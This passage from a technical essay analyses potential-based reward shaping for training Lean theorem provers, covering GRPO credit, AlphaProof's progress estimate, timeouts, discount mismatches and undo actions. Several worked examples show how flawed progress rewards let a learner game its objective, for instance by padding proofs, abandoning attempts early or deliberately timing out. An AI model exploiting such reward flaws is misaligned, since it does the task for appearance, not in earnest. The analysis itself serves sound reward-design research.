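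Sometimes a designer wants the reward to change which proof is best. AlphaProof's −1 per tactic, treated as an addition to a final reward, fails the loop test because it is meant to favor short proofs. Ren and colleagues wanted proofs that follow their plans. In these cases the tests correctly show that the reward changes the objective, and the designer has to defend the new objective directly. Ren and colleagues limited the extra reward to the early steps of training, which is a compromise, since the model learns to follow its plans and the later steps train on verified proofs alone.

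A bonus given only on success also provides a learner with no information about its failed attempts. Ji and colleagues' training skips every group in which all the attempts fail, so their subgoal credit can only rank successful proofs against one another. That may be why the credit made so little difference.

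## The case that exact invariance is not worth insisting on

Ji and colleagues' subgoal credit fails both tests for a potential, yet the prover they trained with it did about as well as the one they trained on success alone. The third view accepts results like this and judges a progress reward only by how many theorems the prover can finish. On this view, the potential form can even do harm by cancelling the signal the designer wanted to add.

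### When a correct potential does nothing

This happens with GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse for training language models to reason using checkable rewards. The basic form, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed, gives every token of an answer the same credit. Kim and Yun also use this as their outcome term.

With γ = 1 and Φ set to zero at every ending, shaping adds the same −Φ(start) to the total reward of every answer in a group. This doesn't change the rewards' differences from the group average or their standard deviation, so each answer's credit stays the same.

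The table shows a group of four attempts, one of which succeeds, with Φ = −(open goals). The theorem starts with one open goal, so −Φ(start) is 1. Credits are in brackets.

| Attempt | Final reward only | With shaping | With shaping, final potential left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 (1.5) | 2 (1.5) | 2 (1.22) |
| Failure, one goal open | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (−0.5) | 0 (0) |
| Failure, one goal open | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (−0.5) | 0 (0) |
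| Failure, three goals open | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (−0.5) | −2 (−1.22) |

If all four attempts fail, the shaped totals are all 1, and every credit is still zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that GRPO also loses its signal on problems that are too easy, but a progress reward matters most on hard problems, where a correct potential cannot provide one.

In the last column, the trainer breaks the rule for endings and lets each attempt keep the potential of its last state. Failed attempts then get different totals, which restores partial credit, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose one prover splits the goal into three, finishes the proof 30% of the time, and otherwise stops with all three goals open. It averages 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8. A prover that never gets past the first goal averages 0, so training would favor the one that proves nothing. With the rule in force, the first prover averages 1.3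 and the second averages 1.

When each answer gets one total reward, an extra reward can change the credits only if it gives different totals to different attempts at the same theorem. A potential gives them all the same total, so the designer has to choose between exact invariance and an extra reward that changes the credits.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, let correct answers earn different total rewards but limited the difference. They trained a model to judge how well organized and free of redundancy a piece of reasoning is, working with ordinary language rather than Lean. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the judge's score. Three language models trained with this reward under GRPO scored on average 2 to 4 points higher on science and mathematics benchmarks than when trained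 on correctness alone.

Their theorem states that the new reward preserves the set of optimal policies, but the formula supports only a weaker claim. Suppose two correct answers to a question earn 0.95 and 0.85. If only correctness counts, always giving either one is optimal, but under the new reward only always giving the first is. The best policy still avoids wrong answers wherever it can. For imperfect policies, the cap on the bonus limits the damage, as it would for a capped subgoal credit, because a less accurate model can earn more reward only if the more accurate model's success rate is less than 1.25 times its own. The reward does nothing for a group in which every answer is wrong.

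### Credit for single tactics

A potential can make a difference when the trainer credits each tactic with the rewards that follow it. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that variants of GRPO with step-level rewards can do this. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards from a state s to the end of the attempt add up to −Φ(s), so the tactic chosen in s gets

credit = final reward − Φ(s)

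Φ(s) now works as a *baseline*, a number the trainer subtracts whichever tactic the prover chose. Subtracting it does not change the average training update. If a prover picks two tactics equally often, a baseline of 0.5 weakens the push towards each by the same amount, and the two changes cancel. They also cancel when the prover picks one tactic less often, because the training formula gives rarer choices a proportionally larger push.

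A good baseline does reduce noise. Suppose the prover succeeds 90% of the time from some state, and the trainer subtracts only the group average of 0.25. The tactic it chooses there usually gets a credit of 0.75, even if it is no better than the alternatives. If the trainer subtracts Φ = 0.9 instead, the tactic gets 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, which averages to zero. The mean squared credit falls from 0.51 to 0.09. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), the expected reward is the baseline that minimizes noise under suitable conditions. So the best potential for reducing noise is the prover's own chance of finishing the proof from each state.

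PPO, an older training method, trains a second network to estimate the chance of finishing the proof from the current state and uses that estimate as a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the second network because it takes about as much memory and computation as the prover itself. If a trainer has an accurate network of this kind, shaping has no effect, because the network learns the shaped value V − Φ. The credit becomes (final reward − Φ) − (V − Φ), and Φ cancels. So a potential helps only when the trainer has no such network or the network is still inaccurate.

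Step-level credit can also penalize an attempt for its length. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, the trainer normalizes the rewards of all steps in the group, then sums the normalized rewards that follow each token. Normalizing subtracts the average step reward from every step's reward, so a longer attempt loses more. The next table shows the credit for the first tactic in four attempts with 20 tactics in total, before division by the standard deviation. The potential is again −(open goals).

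| Attempt | Tactics | Credit without shaping | Credit with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Failure | 5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Failure | 3 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Failure | 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The shaping adds 1 to every attempt's total reward, which raises the average step reward from 0.05 to 0.25. The successful proof now loses 2.5 for its length and ranks last. The potential is sound. The problem comes from normalizing the rewards before adding them up, and a trainer can avoid it by adding them up first.

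GRPO may also have less need of progress rewards for single tactics than its formula suggests. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that it already assigns credit to individual steps when several answers begin in the same way. Suppose two of four attempts open with tactic A and one of them succeeds, while the two that open with tactic B both fail. The credits add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for A and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for B, so training favors A without any reward for progress. Attempts at a Lean theorem often share an opening such as *intro h*, but they have usually diverged later in the proof, where a potential could still help.

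### Finite training

The shaping theorem concerns the optimal policy, but a trainer has to use whatever policy exists when the budget runs out. Müller and Kudenko show that the learned policy can depend heavily on details that don't affect the optimal policy. For example, adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences between states. They tried several constants on a grid where a learner had to reach the opposite corner, with a potential that measured the distance to that corner exactly. They started the learner's estimates at −1, 0 or 1. When only the goal earned a reward, for each starting estimate only one of the constants led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

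They then gave a reward of −1 for every step, as AlphaProof does. With γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of zero, their formula subtracts 20 from the potential everywhere except at the endings. This cancels the −1 on ordinary steps but also adds about 20 for ending the attempt anywhere, including by timeout. Some runs learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out. The theorem implies that exploration would correct this with unlimited training.

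The constant also mattered with neural networks. On Mountain Car, a small control task with a reward of −1 per step, only two of the tested constants led to policies that reliably solved the task. These experiments used Q-learning and a neural version of it. The findings about particular constants do not apply to GRPO, which removes any constant by subtracting the group average, but two potentials with the same invariance guarantee can still differ greatly in what a learner achieves with them.

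The system in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an attempt, which biases the rewards, but it still recovers the best policy. It first solves a simplified version of the task, for example a map of rooms instead of single squares, and uses the value of each room as the potential. Two learners then train on the same experience. One learns from the biased rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns only from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. The second learner converges to the best policy whatever the bias, as long as the first keeps trying every action occasionally.

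On a map of eight rooms, this system learned noticeably faster than one with the same potential set to zero at the endings. Simplified maps that showed nonexistent passages slowed it down, but it still found the best route. A prover could likewise use one network that explores for progress rewards and another that learns only from the kernel's verdicts. The second network would have to learn from the first network's attempts. Q-learning allows this, but GRPO in its usual form trains on answers from a recent copy of the same model.

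### Methods that seek both

Two other methods aim to keep the best policies without requiring the designer to find a potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in the proof for an earlier method that turned any advice into a learned, changing potential. On a two-by-two grid with advice that pointed away from the goal, the earlier method never settled on the best route. Their corrected version did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice.

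Their own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The learner keeps separate estimates for the original reward and the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training, after which only the original reward counts. Good advice now sped up learning on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, and bad advice did not prevent the learner from finding the best route on the small grid. However, they set the speed of the decline to suit the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after 50 episodes for good advice and after 5 for bad advice. Someone designing a progress reward for a prover would not know in advance whether its advice was good or bad.

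*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps the bonus throughout training and changes it only where it would alter which action is best. A potential adds the same total extra reward to every action in a state, but this method lets the totals differ. It estimates the original reward and the bonus separately. If an action is worse than the policy's average on the original reward, the method cuts its bonus until its combined value is also below average. If the action is at least as good as the average, the method raises the bonus where necessary.

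For example, suppose a prover in some tactic state has a 30% chance of success and expects 0.1 in bonuses, for an average value of 0.4. One tactic lowers the chance of success to 20% but earns a bonus of 0.5, with no further bonuses, so it is worth 0.7. The method cuts the bonus to just under 0.2, which brings the tactic's value just below 0.4. It would not change a bonus of 0.15, because the tactic would then be worth only 0.35.

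Forbes and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that learners usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Methods that later subtract the bonuses did worse than the plain bonus, which has no invariance guarantee. The version that subtracts everything at the end of the attempt never scored a point, because the amount subtracted grows with the delay. With γ = 0.99, a bonus subtracted 999 steps later is about 23,000 times its original size. Explicit shaping did well at first and declined as its weight approached zero. The best action-dependent variant, which phases in the corrections gradually, beat the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038).

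Provers usually train with γ = 1, so the subtraction would not explode. But on a theorem the prover has never proved, the estimated chance of success may be zero for every tactic. No tactic would then count as worse than average, so the method would not cut any bonuses, and padding would keep its full reward until the prover first proved the theorem.

### AlphaProof's progress estimate

AlphaProof avoids most of these difficulties by keeping its progress estimate out of the reward. The only reward that Hubert and colleagues describe is −1 per tactic. A network learns to predict the return, which is minus the number of tactics still needed (on the longest branch, if the goal splits). The search converts the prediction into a score by raising a discount factor to the power of that number minus one. With a factor of 0.9, a tactic with a prediction of three would score 0.81, and one with a prediction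 of ten would score 0.39. The search chooses what to try next by combining this score with the policy's probability for the tactic and how often it has already explored that tactic.

Hubert and colleagues discard failed searches and train AlphaProof's policy to imitate the tactics in verified proofs and disproofs, with a tenth of each batch taken from human proofs in Mathlib. If the network overrates a dead end, the search wastes time there, but the prover gets no reward for reaching it. This is less of a departure from shaping than it appears because, by Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential also acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is. AlphaProof uses such an estimate to guide its search, where a mistake wastes computation but cannot change the objective.

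Because the network never trains on failed attempts, it may fail to recognize dead ends, as George and colleagues' predictor may.

AlphaProof also faces sparse rewards, and it handles them with easier problems instead of partial credit. Its training set held about 80 million formal statements. A scheduler favored new statements and those that the prover solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure. For the hardest theorems, AlphaProof also generates hundreds of thousands of variants, including simplifications and possible lemmas, and trains on them. Training on these variants raised the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems it could prove to 58.3%, from 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one Google TPU. The kernel can check a complete proof of an easier variant, so rewarding this kind of progress requires no potential.

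But this approach takes a lot of compute. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, and the extra training on variants took up to 500 TPU-days per problem. A team with a small fraction of that compute has more reason to want a signal from failed attempts. AlphaProof's results show that a strong prover can do without progress rewards, but they don't rule out that a well-designed one would have reduced the compute needed for training.

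### Raw scores against differences

The most direct test of the third view would be to train the same prover twice on one progress signal, once with the raw score as the reward and once with the change in the score. None of the prover studies cited above, including Kim and Yun's, reports this comparison.

The closest comparison comes from robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run. They rewarded upright posture, body height and regular joint positions, using either the raw scores or the changes in them. Over ten runs of each, rewarding the changes led to only marginally faster learning and better running. So far this supports the third view.

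The larger difference appeared when they varied the weights on the extra rewards from a tenth to ten times their original values. The differenced rewards gave similar results throughout, but with large weights on the raw scores, the robot pursued the scores at the expense of running. Even at the original weights, the raw scores had a stronger effect on the robot's behaviour. Its height averaged 0.596 metres with raw scores and 0.639 with differenced ones, against a target of 0.60. If the same holds for provers, a designer who does not know how much weight to give a critic's score has a practical reason to use differences, even without caring about ideal policies.

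Jeon and colleagues also accepted the loss of strict invariance. They found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward, so they used the plain change in the score. Since their learner discounted its return by 0.99 per step, this amounts to the exact form plus 1% of the raw score at every step. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a similar extra term taught robots to linger near the end of a task. It did no visible harm in Jeon and colleagues' work, perhaps because their robot was learning to run, a task with no end to delay. A proof does have an end, so a prover trained with γ below 1 is closer to Tan and colleagues' robots.

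## Failed attempts, timeouts and discounting

Most attempts at a hard theorem fail, and the three views imply different rewards for failure. The potential form gives all failures at a given theorem the same total reward. Many current reward schemes give more for a near miss, and someone who cares only about the number of theorems proved may accept that, because it gives the prover something to learn from when no attempt succeeds.

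### How a proof attempt ends

To apply the ending rule, which sets the potential of the last state to zero, a trainer has to recognise every kind of ending.

| Ending | Last state | Applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts the proof | No open goals | A goal count is already zero here; a trainer must reset a critic's score |
| The prover gives up | A tactic state with open goals | Zero, however many goals remain |
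| The prover makes an error it cannot repair | A proof text with a failed tactic | Zero, if the system allows no second try |
| The prover runs out of tokens | A text that may stop in the middle of a tactic | Zero at the cut; earlier states keep their potentials |
| Lean runs out of time | Often unknown | Zero, but the trainer may lack the earlier potentials too |
| The search uses up its budget | Many unfinished states | Zero at the end of each path that the trainer rewards |

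When a step-level prover tries a tactic that fails, Lean leaves the tactic state unchanged and the prover can try another. In a whole-proof system without repair, the same error makes the whole attempt fail.

Kim and Yun give no tactic rewards to proofs that time out in Lean. Under potential-based shaping, this rule would not be neutral between timeouts and other failures. Suppose γ = 1 and a critic scores the bare theorem at 0.3. Shaping then adds a total of −0.3 to every attempt that Lean can check, but 0 to an attempt that times out. When a proof is likely to fail, the prover would therefore get more reward by writing something too slow to check. The trainer can fix this by giving each timed-out attempt a single reward of −0.3, which requires only the critic's score for the theorem statement.

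### A worse prover with a higher score

Suppose a finished proof earns 1, γ = 1, and Φ is −0.1 times the number of open goals. Strategy A splits the theorem into cases, proves it 30% of the time, and otherwise stops with four goals open. Strategy B is more cautious, proves it 25% of the time, and otherwise stops with one goal open. Suppose also that training omits the ending rule, so each failed attempt keeps its last potential. Both strategies start from the same theorem, so the table leaves out the constant −Φ(start).

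| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average final reward | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average potential left at the end | 0.70 × −0.4 = −0.28 | 0.75 × −0.1 = −0.075 |
| Average total | 0.02 | 0.175 |

Training would favor B, the worse prover. The weight is only 0.1 per goal, against a final reward of 1, but failures are common and each one counts. The order reverses at any weight above about 0.024 per goal.

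Setting the final potential to zero restores the comparison of 0.30 against 0.25. Suppose an attempt splits the goal into four, closes three of them and gives up. The split earns −0.3, closing the three goals earns +0.3, and giving up raises the potential from −0.1 to 0, which earns +0.1, for a total of 0.1. An attempt that gives up right after the split earns −0.3 and then +0.4, which is also 0.1. The first attempt's final reward is 0.3 smaller, which cancels the 0.3 it earned for closing goals, so it keeps no partial credit once it ends.

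A nonzero final potential can also work. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the more general condition that, at each step, the expected discounted final potential minus the current potential must not depend on the action chosen. This still does not allow partial credit for failed attempts. If Φ depends only on the current state, the expected discounted final potential must be the same whichever tactic the prover picks, but a designer who rewards near misses wants it to differ.

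A designer can instead limit the damage by keeping all final potentials, including that of a finished proof, between −0.05 and 0. Two provers' average final potentials then differ by at most 0.05, so a worse prover can overtake a better one only if their success rates are less than five percentage points apart. This keeps some signal in groups where every attempt fails, but it can rank nearly equal provers in the wrong order.

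### The reward for giving up

Because Φ is negative in this example, giving up with four goals open earns +0.4, while closing one of them earns only +0.1. The best policy doesn't change, but a learner that can't yet estimate long-term returns accurately may favor giving up.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports a similar result in navigation. Learners were trained with PPO to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. Stepping into lava ended the attempt with no final reward. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and was set to zero when an attempt ended at the goal or in lava. With straight-line distance, a step into lava halfway along the route earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12.

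During the first 500,000 training steps, learners died in 22.5% of their attempts without shaping and in 53.3% with the straight-line potential, which did not clearly speed up learning. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava raised early deaths only to 28.9%, and those learners reached a final success rate of 93%, against 76% without shaping. A good potential can therefore help overall even if it causes more early deaths. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death rates as exploratory, and a prover's failures may not resemble deaths in lava. Still, anyone who uses minus the number of open goals, instead of a positive potential such as 1/(1 + open goals), should check whether the prover starts to abandon proofs early.

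### Why the remaining budget belongs to the state

Suppose one goal is open, and on each try the prover has a 0.5 chance of finding the one tactic that would close it. A failed try leaves the goal unchanged but uses up part of the budget. The prover's chance of finishing is 0.875 with three tries left, 0.75 with two, 0.5 with one, and 0 with none. The tactic state in Lean is the same in all four cases, so a potential that depends only on the tactic state can't equal the chance of finishing.

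Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a two-state task. The learner starts in the first state and can stay there for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to jump on the last step before the time limit. If the learner cannot tell how much time remains, its best policy for any limit longer than one step is never to jump.

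They also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding this input significantly improved performance and stability. The advantage was clearest with γ = 1, where PPO without it often diverged. Theorem provers usually train with γ = 1, although GRPO does not learn the value estimates that contributed to this divergence.

The best tactic can also depend on how much of the budget remains. With twenty tactics left, splitting a goal may be the best choice. With one left, splitting cannot finish the proof, so the prover should try an automatic tactic such as *simp*. A whole-proof system can judge from its own text how much of a fixed token limit it has used, but not how many seconds Lean will need. A step-level prover that reads only the open goals can judge neither. Even the time already used does not always determine how much remains. AlphaProof's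 scheduler allows more search after each failure, so two attempts that have used the same amount of search can have different amounts left.

Including the budget in the state also removes an apparent inconsistency in the ending rule, which gives the same tactic state potential zero if the attempt stops there and its ordinary potential if the attempt continues. With the budget included, these are two different states, so Φ has a single value for each state.

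Making Φ depend on the remaining budget can also improve the credit for single tactics. In the example with three tries, let Φ be the chance of finishing within the remaining budget. Three failed tries then receive rewards of −0.125, −0.25 and −0.5. If Φ is instead 0.5 whenever the goal is open, they receive 0, 0 and −0.5, so the last try gets the whole penalty even though the first two were just as bad.

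### Limits that exist only in training

Some time limits are part of the task, such as a benchmark's fixed limit on computation. Others only keep training from spending too long on one attempt. A trainer who stops attempts after twenty tactics, but plans to allow two hundred when using the prover, does not want it to learn that proofs longer than twenty tactics are worthless.

For this second case, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the last state to the return, as if the attempt had continued. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

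The trainer should set the potential to zero when an attempt really ends, but keep its ordinary value when the attempt is cut off and a critic's estimate stands in for the rest. Suppose γ = 1 and an attempt is cut off with four goals open, where Φ is −0.4 and the true chance of finishing is 0.2. A critic that has learned from shaped rewards estimates 0.2 − Φ, which is 0.6. If the trainer keeps the potential of −0.4 in the last step and adds the critic's 0.6, the result is the correct 0.2, apart from the usual −Φ(start). If it sets the last potential to zero and adds 0.6, the total is 0.4 too high, and the excess grows with every goal left open. GRPO in its usual form has no critic to supply the estimate, so it can only set the potential to zero.

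If the trainer applies neither correction, a leftover potential does less harm the later the attempt ends, provided γ is below 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their limit of 324 steps, where discounting at γ = 0.99 shrinks it to about 4% of its original size. After twenty tactics, the potential would still be at 82%, and with γ = 1 it does not shrink.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) derives a step limit long enough for the best policy to remain best under shaping. The limit depends on the gap between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.05, and both rewards and potentials between 0 and 1, it is about 757 steps. The formula gives no limit for γ = 1.

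They also prove that, in tasks with a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the limit. They therefore left the final potential in place on the eight-room map from *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, and their single learner did better than that paper's pair of learners. The result is reassuring for navigation, where a competent policy reaches the goal every time, but it doesn't apply to strategies A and B, which fail in most of their attempts.

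### Planning with a cut-off horizon

In planning, keeping the potential of the last state instead of setting it to zero can help guide the search. Suppose a search looks two tactics ahead and no proof is that short. Every plan has a final reward of 0, so the search can't rank them by that reward alone. If it adds the potential of the last state, a plan that ends with one open goal scores −0.1 and a plan that ends with four scores −0.4.

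Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, tested shaping for planners that look only a few steps ahead and work with probabilities over possible states because they see their surroundings imperfectly. In their test problem, an agent on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. The agent can check a rock before sampling it, but the check is not fully reliable. A planner with a short horizon tends to take the certain 10 for leaving and miss the rocks.

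All three of their potentials improved on the unshaped reward at the shortest horizons, and none did significantly worse than plain planning at longer ones. The most successful potential prioritized becoming more certain about the rocks before leaving. A prover could similarly use a potential to keep exploring a promising split when the proof lies beyond the search horizon.

However, the guarantee is weaker than the one for training. Grześ reports that Eck and colleagues later proved invariance only in the limit, as the horizon approaches infinity. With a short horizon, the potential at the cut-off can change which plan looks best, as it does for strategies A and B. Grześ regards the two results as complementary. Planning needs a non-zero potential at the cut-off, so its guarantee requires a long horizon, while learning with a zero final potential keeps the guarantee at any horizon.

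As with AlphaProof's progress estimate, a mistake also does less harm in planning than in training. A search that ranks the wrong plan highest wastes some computation, but it can correct the error when it runs again from the next state.

### When the discount factors do not match

Even when every ending is handled correctly, the extra rewards cancel only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the return. Suppose the return uses γ = 0.99, but the trainer rewards the plain difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Tactic t takes the prover from s_(t−1) to s_t, and the return weights its reward by γ^(t−1).

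An intermediate state s_t then enters the sum twice. On arrival it adds γ^(t−1)Φ(s_t). On departure, one tactic later, it subtracts γ^t Φ(s_t). The difference is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1)Φ(s_t). Adding this over all intermediate states, with the final potential at zero, gives

total extra reward = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−1)Φ(s_t)

where t runs from 1 to N − 1 for an attempt of N tactics. The first term is the usual constant. The second depends on the states the prover passes through, so it can change which policy is best.

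With Φ = −(open goals), the second term is a penalty of 0.01 for every goal open after each tactic, slightly reduced by discounting. This discourages splitting. For example, suppose a theorem has two eleven-tactic proofs. The first splits the goal into ten cases and then closes one case per tactic. The second proves ten facts in turn, keeping a single goal open until the last tactic closes it.

| | Ten cases at once | One goal at a time |
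|---|---|---|
| Open goals after each tactic | 10, 9, 8, … 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, … 1, 0 |
| Discounted final reward | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Total fee | −0.534 | −0.096 |
| Final reward minus fee | 0.371 | 0.809 |

The proofs are both correct and have the same length, and the exact shaping reward would give them the same total. Under the plain difference, the second approach would score higher even if it succeeded only 52% of the time and the case split always succeeded. A smaller weight reduces this distortion, so at 0.1 per goal the second approach would need to succeed about 95% of the time to match the case split.

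Positive potentials reverse the sign, so the penalty becomes a reward for staying in a promising state, as it did for Tan and colleagues' robots. Suppose Φ is 0.9 in the current state, and the prover has one tactic that will either finish the proof, with probability 0.6, or ruin it. Trying it at once earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average. If the prover first makes fifty harmless moves, which earn nothing, discounting shrinks the −0.3 to −0.18, so waiting looks better. With the exact form, each harmless move earns −0.009, which brings the total for waiting to −0.54 and makes trying at once the better choice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same risk in repeated per-step bonuses, which can favor longer attempts or later endings.

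The opposite mismatch is just as possible for provers. A trainer might copy the shaping formula with γ = 0.99 but add up the rewards of an attempt without discounting, which amounts to γ = 1. This leaves an extra term of −(1 − γ) times the sum of the intermediate potentials. With Φ = −(open goals), the prover receives an extra 0.01 per open goal after every tactic. A hundred tactics that leave ten goals open therefore earn about 10, far more than the reward for a proof.

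Khabibullaev and Dandekar found a similar pattern on a grid with a wall in place of the lava, using the shortest-path potential and a narrower view. Three of ten runs never learned the task. In those runs, the undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for attempts that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 for attempts that reached the goal. They then shifted the potential to penalize standing still, and two of ten new runs still failed. The leftover term therefore does not explain the failures by itself, especially since the learner discounted its rewards.

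### Two ways to prefer short proofs

Discounting the final reward and subtracting a penalty for each tactic both favor short proofs, but they give different returns for failed attempts and long proofs. The table compares a discount factor of 0.99 with a penalty of 0.01 per tactic and no discounting. The reward for a finished proof is 1 before any discount or penalty.

| Attempt | γ = 0.99 | Charge of 0.01 per tactic |
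|---|---|---|
| Proof in 10 tactics | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Proof in 20 tactics | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Proof in 150 tactics | 0.22 | −0.50 |
| Failure after 20 tactics | 0 | −0.20 |
| Giving up before the first tactic | 0 | 0 |

Discounting and the charge give almost the same return for short proofs. But under discounting a proof always earns a positive return and a failure earns zero, while under the charge a 150-tactic proof scores worse than no attempt. Suppose a prover has a 1% chance of proving a hard theorem in twenty tactics. The expected return from trying is about +0.008 with discounting and −0.19 with the charge, so the charge teaches the prover to give up on the theorems it most needs to practise. Exact shaping would not fix this, because it preserves the original objective.

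AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic would have the same problem if failed attempts counted, since an attempt that stopped immediately would get the highest return. Training only on finished proofs avoids this. For undiscounted tasks without a step limit, Grześ states the usual condition that the goal must be reachable from every state and all other states must have negative rewards. Lean does not satisfy this condition, because one bad tactic can leave an unprovable goal.

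Discounting can also reverse the ranking of strategies A and B without any progress reward. If A's proofs take thirty tactics and B's take five, a discount factor of 0.99 gives A an average return of 0.224 and B 0.240. Setting γ = 1 with a firm limit directly expresses the aim of proving as many theorems as possible within a fixed budget.

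## Backtracking and what counts as the state

People writing Lean proofs often try a tactic, dislike the result and delete it. Whether a prover in training can do the same depends on how its designers define the state. The definition also matters for shaping, because a potential assigns one number to each state. Provers use three definitions of the state.

| State | What the prover can do about a bad tactic | Can a state recur? |
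|---|---|---|
| The proof text so far | Nothing, because the text only grows | No |
| The tactic state, with undo as an action | Spend an action on undoing it | Yes |
| The whole search tree | Work on another open node | No, unless an action changes nothing |

### Text that only grows

In Kim and Yun's setting, the state is the proof text so far, and Lean's messages affect the reward but never the next state. The prover can't remove a line, and Lean rejects any proof that contains an error, so a proof can't succeed after its first error. A tactic that Lean accepts can also make the proof impossible to finish. For example, applying *exfalso* after *intro h* in the proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p changes the goal to False, which doesn't follow from p ∧ q.

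Kim and Yun argue for crediting each tactic only with its own score. In most reinforcement learning, a poor step can still earn a high return if later rewards are high. They say this could be unsound in a proof, because no step after a failed tactic is valid. Their argument doesn't apply to a prover that can backtrack, since its successful attempts may contain mistakes that it later removed.

When the state is the proof text so far and each tactic adds to that text, only one sequence of tactics leads to each state. With γ = 1, any reward that scores a tactic from the text up to that point is therefore potential-based, with the running total of the reward as the potential. This holds even for the padding trick, but the rule for endings then cancels the reward gained from padding.

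When the state is the text written so far, a progress reward can therefore fail to be a potential difference in only two ways. Its score for a tactic may depend on what the prover writes later, as Kim and Yun's scores do, or the trainer may not subtract the accumulated progress reward at the end of the proof attempt.

### Undoing a tactic

A step-level prover can have an undo action if the training system can save and restore each tactic state. Loops are then possible, and with γ below 1 some of them seem to earn a net positive shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.99, Φ = −(number of open goals), and the prover is in a state s with two open goals. It splits one of them, which leaves three, and then undoes the split.

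| Action | Extra reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a goal | 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Undo | 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.0098 |
| Total | | | 0.0398 |

The potential of the three-goal state cancels, leaving the prover with a reward of (γ² − 1)Φ(s) = −0.0199 × −2, or about +0.04, for returning to the state where it started.

The detour does not increase the total shaping reward, because it delays all later rewards by two steps, which discounts them by a factor of 0.9801. Without the detour, the shaping rewards from s to the end of the attempt total −Φ(s), which is 2. With it, they total 0.0398 + 0.9801 × 2, which is also 2. Repeating the detour forever gives the same total, 0.0398/(1 − 0.9801) = 2.

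Single steps in a loop can earn positive shaping rewards. The theorem implies only that no policy can raise its total by looping, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes state it too strongly, as if a loop earned no shaping reward at all. In the example, if the proof needs three more tactics, the detour lowers the discounted final reward from 0.980 to 0.961, exactly as it would without shaping.

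Undo also requires the state to include the earlier tactic states that the prover could restore, as well as the open goals. Two routes can lead to the same goals, and undoing the last tactic then leads to a different tactic state on each route. A potential can ignore the earlier states and score only the current goals, and its rewards will still cancel.

But the ideal potential must depend on it. After *exfalso* in the example above, no proof exists from the current goal, so the number of tactics still needed is undefined. With undo, the prover needs four more actions, one to undo *exfalso* and three to finish the proof. If Φ is minus the number of actions needed, it goes from −3 to −4 and back to −3, so the shaping reward is −1 for the mistake and +1 for undoing it. If the prover had applied two more tactics after *exfalso*, it would need six actions, even if those tactics had left the goal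 unchanged. Kim and Yun's ideal potential is too low for a prover with undo, since it never recovers after an error.

Undoing a tactic does not restore the budget either. In the earlier example with one open goal and three tries left, a bad tactic and its undo use two tries and lower the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.5. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards over this detour sum to −0.375 if the potential equals the chance of success, and to zero if it depends only on the goals.

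### Jumping around a search tree

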